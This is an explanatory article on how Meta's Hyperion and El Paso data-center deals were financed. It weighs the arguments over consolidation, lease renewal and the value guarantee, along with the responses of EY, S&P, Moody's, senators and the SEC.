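In July 2026, BlackRock led a similar financing for a Meta data center of about 1 gigawatt in El Paso, Texas. Sopaipilla Investor has the same role as Beignet, and Meta will rent the campus from 2028. The ownership split, the four-year renewals and Meta's promise to cover large construction overruns all follow Hyperion's. S&P rated the bonds A+, as it had Beignet's, and its analyst Viviane Gosselin described the deal as almost a copy of the earlier one.

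Investors nevertheless wanted a higher return. In early talks, the yield was above 7 percent, and some buyers asked for a spread about 0.4 points higher than Hyperion's, according to 赵's *AI烧钱开始涨价！Meta再融资120亿美元，借钱成本明显上升*, which cites the Financial Times. Hindustan Times' *The Price to Finance the AI Data Center Boom Is Rising* (2026) reported that the final sale raised $12.5 billion at a higher interest rate than Hyperion's. An extra 0.4 points would cost $50 million a year on that amount, or about $109 million a year on a sale the size of Hyperion's.

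The main change between the two deals was that investors had been offered a great deal of AI debt and wanted a better return for taking on more. The structure is unlikely to explain the increase, because El Paso had two more ratings than Hyperion, both higher than S&P's, and investors had nine months' experience with the earlier deal. Beignet's bonds already yielded about 7 percent by then, so El Paso's buyers were asking for roughly the yield they could get on Hyperion debt.

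The El Paso deal also shows how bonds like these can be riskier than Meta's own. If a serious accident delays the project by more than 18 months, Meta can end the lease without penalty. The bonds also aren't directly secured by the property, so the lenders can't simply seize the buildings if Sopaipilla fails to pay.

Hyperion's bondholders may face similar limits. S&P described their bonds as "senior secured," meaning the bondholders have a claim on particular assets and rank ahead of other lenders. But Beignet's main asset is its stake in the venture, two steps up the ownership chain from the company that owns the campus, so that stake is probably the bondholders' security. It would be worth little if the campus were unfinished and Meta no longer had to rent it.

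## The dispute over keeping the debt off Meta's balance sheet

Meta's balance sheet shows its stake in the venture, but not the campus or Beignet's bonds. Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted this treatment. Jonathan Weil of the Wall Street Journal, the rating agency Moody's and four US senators have criticized it.

### Three separate judgments

Meta had to judge whether it controls the venture, whether it will renew its leases and whether it will owe a payment under the residual value guarantee. Each judgment follows its own accounting rule and affects a different part of Meta's accounts.

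| Question | Rule | Meta's answer | Effect of the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Meta control the venture? | Meta must consolidate the venture if it directs the activities that matter most to the venture's results and could gain or lose significantly | No | The campus goes on Meta's balance sheet |
| Will Meta renew its leases? | Later terms count only if renewal is "reasonably certain" | It counts only the first four years | A lease liability of about $37 billion in 2029, instead of $11 billion |
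| Will Meta owe a guarantee payment? | A payment counts only if it is "probable" | No | Meta records the payment it expects to make |

The lease estimates assume level rent, annual payments and an interest rate of 5.5 percent. Companies record a lease on their balance sheet when it begins, so neither amount would appear there before 2029.

Consolidation might add less to Meta's reported debt than critics expect. Rich Duprey writes in *Uh-Oh! Is Meta Platforms Following in Enron's Footsteps?* that $27 billion of assets and debt could appear on Meta's books. But the venture is still spending its budget. If Meta's $2.37 billion stake is a fifth of the venture's value, the venture was worth only about $12 billion in March 2026.

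The bonds are Beignet's debt, not the venture's. If Meta consolidated only the venture, it would add the campus to its assets and would normally show Beignet's 80 percent stake as equity belonging to other owners. To put the bonds on its balance sheet, Meta would probably have to consolidate Beignet too, or treat Beignet's contributions to the venture as loans. The public documents don't settle whether consolidating the venture would require either step. Including the bonds would have added about 46 percent to the $58.7 billion of long-term debt Meta had in March.

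Consolidating the joint venture would also make the other two questions largely irrelevant, because a company's accounts leave out rent it owes, or guarantees it gives, to an entity it consolidates.

### Meta's argument that it lacks control

The venture is a variable interest entity, so voting rights do not determine who controls it. A company must consolidate such an entity if it is the primary beneficiary, meaning it has both power over the entity's most important activities and a potentially significant share of its gains or losses. Meta argues that it lacks that power, but does not deny that it could lose a lot of money.

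In its report for March 2026, Meta wrote that it considered the venture's purpose and the future conditions that could affect the venture's cash flow or the value of its property, including expected guarantee payments. It concluded that the most important decisions concern "remarketing the data center campus," which includes negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. Meta said it is not the primary beneficiary because it does not have the power to direct those decisions. It acknowledged that it provides construction management, administration and property management to the venture.

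The terms of the leases support this argument. The finance consultant Vinod Kothari writes in *Meta-morphed* that the leases are triple-net, meaning that the landlord is not responsible for maintenance, repairs or insurance. How well the buildings are managed would therefore mostly affect Meta, as the tenant. The venture's income is fairly predictable while Meta stays but much less so once it leaves. Meta can renew for a total of only 20 years, so the owners will eventually need a new agreement with Meta, another tenant or a buyer.

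The guarantee weakens the argument, however. Suppose Meta leaves when the guarantee threshold is $20 billion. If Blue Owl's side raises the sale price from $12 billion to $15 billion, Meta's payment falls from $8 billion to $5 billion, and the venture still receives $20 billion. If Blue Owl's side raises the price from $24 billion to $27 billion, the venture keeps the extra $3 billion. So while the guarantee applies, remarketing matters most to the venture if the campus is worth more than the threshold. S&P reported that an outside appraisal was well above the guaranteed amount, which helps Meta's case, but Meta has not published the appraisal.

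### The critics' case

Weil objected to the accounting in a November 2025 article, "AI Meets Aggressive Accounting at Meta's Gigantic New Data Center." He wrote that the result "looks too good to be true, and it probably is" (quoted in Pixel Envy's *Meta's Accounting of Its Louisiana Data Centre 'Strains Credibility'*). He also noted that construction was well under way when Meta moved the project off its books (DSHR's Blog, 2025). His second article, in February 2026, contrasted Meta's expertise in operating data centers with Blue Owl's role as an investment company (GMT8 Press, *Meta spun off a $27 billion data center project*, 2026).

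Weil also doubted whether buildings designed for Meta's specialized needs were really general-purpose property, the accounting writers Olga Usvyatsky and Francine McKenna explain in *Beyond the hype*, published with Usvyatsky's newsletter Deep Quarry. If nobody else would want the buildings, Blue Owl's power to find new tenants is worth little.

Meta's renewal rights are the critics' best argument. Meta decides every four years whether to renew its leases, and if it keeps renewing, Blue Owl's side will have no empty buildings to remarket until 2049. Meta is also building the campus and will manage it. Together, these rights and roles could give Meta more influence over the venture's results than Blue Owl's funds have.

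Meta could point out that many tenants have renewal options and do not consolidate their landlords, but few tenants also build the property, own a fifth of the landlord and guarantee the property's value. How much Meta's management role matters depends partly on whether Blue Owl's funds can replace the company as manager, which Meta has not disclosed.

#### Whether Meta can bear the risk without having control

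A company can bear a venture's risk and still keep the venture's debt off its balance sheet, because the rule requires both power over the venture and exposure to its risk before the debt is included. This answers the question in the IFR column of how something can be "off-balance sheet while being so clearly on risk." Similarly, a parent who guarantees a child's mortgage may have to repay the whole loan but cannot decide whether to sell the house.

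IFR also thought Meta's denial of control would make bondholders uncomfortable. The denial shouldn't matter much to them, since Meta has to honor its leases and guarantee whether or not it controls the venture.

Large exposure to losses is still a reason to examine control more closely. Under the US consolidation standard, companies should consider whether their economic interest in an entity is disproportionately greater than their stated power over it. Meta owns 20 percent of the venture but reports that it could lose up to about $46 billion, more than the entire construction budget. This makes IFR's question fair, though it does not prove that Meta has control.

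### Whether Meta will renew or pay

Weil argued that some of Meta's assumptions are implausible and that others are in tension with each other. One apparent tension is that Meta does not treat renewal as reasonably certain, yet considers a guarantee payment unlikely. If Meta may well leave, it needs other companies to want a campus designed for Meta in order to avoid that payment.

The two assumptions can both be true. The rules set no exact percentages, but accountants generally read "reasonably certain" and "probable" as well above 50 percent, often 70 percent or higher. Suppose Meta has a 60 percent chance of renewing, a 20 percent chance of leaving and owing nothing, and a 20 percent chance of leaving and paying the guarantee. Neither renewal nor a guarantee payment is likely enough to meet the accounting threshold, but there is an 80 percent chance that Meta will pay either more rent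 or the guarantee.

Bondholders and accountants see the same contracts so differently partly because the guarantee protects bondholders if Meta doesn't renew its lease. Bondholders can therefore consider renewal and non-renewal together, while Meta's accountants have to test each possibility separately.

Meta's judgment on renewal looks the most vulnerable of the three. Meta plans to expand the site to 5 gigawatts by around 2032, about a year before its first leases could end. Building another 3 gigawatts there and then abandoning the first 2 would be odd. But IFR's *Moody's opinion threatens to derail off-balance-sheet data centre deals* (2026) links short leases to fears that chips will quickly become obsolete. AI companies estimate that chips last up to six years, so those installed in 2029 could be close to replacement in 2033, which would be a natural time to move. Meta doesn't need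 to make the formal judgment until the leases start, when it will know more about its needs.

#### Operating or finance leases

Meta classifies its Hyperion leases as operating leases, which are closer to ordinary rentals, rather than finance leases, which are closer to buying something with borrowed money. Either kind appears on the balance sheet once the lease begins, but investors are more likely to treat a finance lease as debt.

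A lease is normally a finance lease if the present value of the rent and any guaranteed residual value equals or exceeds substantially all of the property's fair value. Companies often use 90 percent as the cutoff. Kothari thinks the guarantee may not count in this test because it comes from the parent company, and that the leases therefore probably qualify as operating leases.

If the guarantee did count, the result could depend on the campus's appraised value. The first four years of rent are worth about $11 billion at the start of the leases. A hypothetical threshold of $25 billion after four years would be worth another $20 billion. The $31 billion total is more than the campus will cost to build. It would stay below 90 percent of the campus's value only if the campus were worth more than about $34 billion when the leases began.

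Kothari also argues more broadly that the debt is in substance Meta's. The bonds depend on the lease payments, and he sees the guarantee as compensation for lost rent, which would make the leases almost impossible to cancel. He is right that Meta's contracts support the bonds. But the guarantee covers a shortfall in the property's value, not lost rent, so his comparison with a lease that cannot be canceled holds only in a weak market.

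### What EY wrote

EY gave Meta's 2025 financial statements an unqualified opinion, concluding that they were fairly stated in all material respects. It also reported a critical audit matter called "Consolidation accounting for a variable interest entity." The US audit regulator requires auditors to report a matter as critical if they discussed it with the company's audit committee and it both relates to material accounts or disclosures and involved especially challenging, subjective or complex judgment.

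EY wrote that auditing Meta's conclusion was "especially challenging due to the significant judgment required." The judgment concerned which activities most affect the venture's results and whether Meta has the power to direct them. EY was therefore addressing Meta's control over the venture, not whether Meta will renew its leases or pay the guarantee.

Weil wrote in February that EY had raised a "red flag" but "ultimately blessed" the accounting, according to the extract in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. The IFR column went further and told investors to read a critical audit matter as a sign of "a borderline call."

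Usvyatsky and McKenna disagree that the auditor's notice of a critical audit matter is a red flag. They write that nothing in the auditing standard links such matters with questionable accounting, and that most of them only identify complicated areas. They add that the notice does not rule out aggressive accounting by Meta, and they take no position on whether Meta should consolidate the venture.

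Their reading of the notice is more accurate, because an estimate can be hard to audit without being close to the limit of what the rules allow. But EY's notice was unusual enough to deserve attention. It was new for Meta that year and concerned a single deal. In incomplete data from February 13, Usvyatsky and McKenna found only a handful of S&P 500 companies whose auditors had reported more such matters than a year earlier.

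IFR also suggested that an important client might be able to influence its auditor. This is a general problem with companies paying for their own audits, and IFR offered no evidence that it affected EY's decision.

The column's prediction that Hyperion might not become a template has held up less well. Meta repeated the structure in El Paso five months later, again keeping most of the cost off its balance sheet, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *BlackRock raises $12bn for Meta's El Paso data centre*. But IFR's main concern was that another company's auditor might reach a different conclusion, which a second Meta deal doesn't test.

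Some critics have compared Hyperion to Enron, the energy company that used special-purpose vehicles to hide debt before it collapsed in 2001. Duprey rejects the comparison because Meta has disclosed the deal, EY has audited it and there is no evidence of fraud. He is right about that, and Meta itself published the $46 billion maximum loss that critics often quote.

### How rating agencies count the debt

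Rating agencies can adjust a company's reported debt when they assess its credit, so they do not have to accept Meta's accounting. Shuli Ren wrote in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives that Meta approached S&P and Moody's before closing the deal to make sure it wouldn't hurt the company's rating.

In October 2025, S&P decided not to add the residual value guarantee (RVG) to Meta's debt because of "significant headroom between the RVG and a third-party appraisal value." IFR reports that S&P considered the importance of a site like Hyperion to Meta's business "normally a reason to consolidate," but thought Meta had enough freedom to leave. S&P said it would keep monitoring the arrangement and could change its adjustment to Meta's debt regardless of the accounting treatment.

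Moody's was more critical in an opinion published on February 23, 2026. It found that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had doubled their lease commitments to $969 billion in 2025, and that more than two-thirds of that was not yet on their balance sheets. David Gonzales, who co-wrote the opinion, told IFR that the accounting was "not in line with the expected economics of this transaction." Moody's said it could add leases and guarantees to a company's debt, case by case.

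Moody's said it was prepared to make an adjustment, but IFR reported no specific amount for Meta. IFR thought the opinion was unlikely to threaten Meta's rating soon, because Meta had relatively little debt.

S&P relied on the guarantee when it rated Beignet's bonds but counted it as zero in Meta's debt. These decisions can be consistent if a payment is unlikely, since bondholders want protection even against unlikely losses. But if there is a meaningful chance of a payment, the expected loss would be a better figure to count than zero or the full $28 billion.

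Ren reported that some fund managers regarded Beignet as effectively a Meta subsidiary, so after buying its bonds they sold some of their Meta bonds to limit their total exposure to Meta.

### What senators and SEC staff have said

Senators Elizabeth Warren, Richard Blumenthal, Chris Van Hollen and Tina Smith wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on January 22, 2026. In the letter, published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026), they cited Hyperion as an example of complicated AI financing and argued that the approach "conceals the company's true financial condition." They asked the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of federal regulators that Bessent chairs, to investigate AI debt and work with the Office of Financial Research to collect data from lenders. They wanted confirmation by February 13 that an investigation had begun. They did not ask for a change to Meta's accounts.

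The senators' request for data is stronger than their claim of concealment. They argued that such deals let companies borrow more than they otherwise could, and noted that Meta announced up to $30 billion of its own bonds days after the Hyperion deal became public. But that timing meant buyers of those bonds could already read about Hyperion. The letter also predates the annual report in which Meta disclosed its maximum loss. Regulators may well not know how much AI debt each bank, insurer and fund holds, and Meta's accounts don't show this. Sa-Pyung Sean Shin raised a similar concern about hidden risk in *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (The Straits Times, 2026), comparing the use of off-balance-sheet debt with the period before the 2008 financial crisis.

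The Treasury did not confirm it would investigate, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren and Blumenthal Introduce the AI Bubble Transparency Act* (2026). The bill, introduced in June, would require the Office of Financial Research to collect the data and the council to publish a report with recommendations.

In December 2025, Ella Karafiat of the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Office of the Chief Accountant discussed data center accounting in general at an accounting conference, Usvyatsky and McKenna report. She said companies need to evaluate power and economic interests over the life of a data center entity, and she mentioned lease questions that arise when a tenant is involved in construction. Those questions matter for Meta because a tenant that controls a building during construction may have to account for it as the owner. Looking at the venture's whole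 life helps Meta's argument about future tenants, but it also means counting the many years in which Meta may manage the campus.

In a separate letter in August 2026, SEC staff agreed that certain data center securitizations, which package data center income into securities, fall outside rules requiring sponsors to keep some of the risk. Stan (2026) notes in *Data centre securitisation* that the letter has no legal force. The letter also does not address whether Meta should consolidate the venture.

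### What evidence would settle the dispute

The venture's ownership and management agreements would be the best evidence of who controls it. Meta's case would be strong if Blue Owl's side could choose new tenants, sell buildings and replace Meta as manager without Meta's consent, and much weaker if Meta could block a sale or a lease to a competitor.

The most useful evidence about whether Meta is likely to renew will come shortly before 2029. If the expansion shares power, cooling or networks with the first buildings, leaving them would be expensive, and Meta would have trouble arguing that renewal is uncertain. A low renewal rent would also weaken that argument. Firm plans to move the work elsewhere would support Meta.

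Whether Meta is likely to owe a payment under its guarantee depends on the threshold schedule and the appraisal, especially whether the appraiser assumed that Meta would stay. An offer from another large company to rent the buildings would be better evidence than an appraisal. If the campus is worth much less without Meta, a payment is more likely, and Meta's claim that finding new tenants matters most to the venture is harder to defend.
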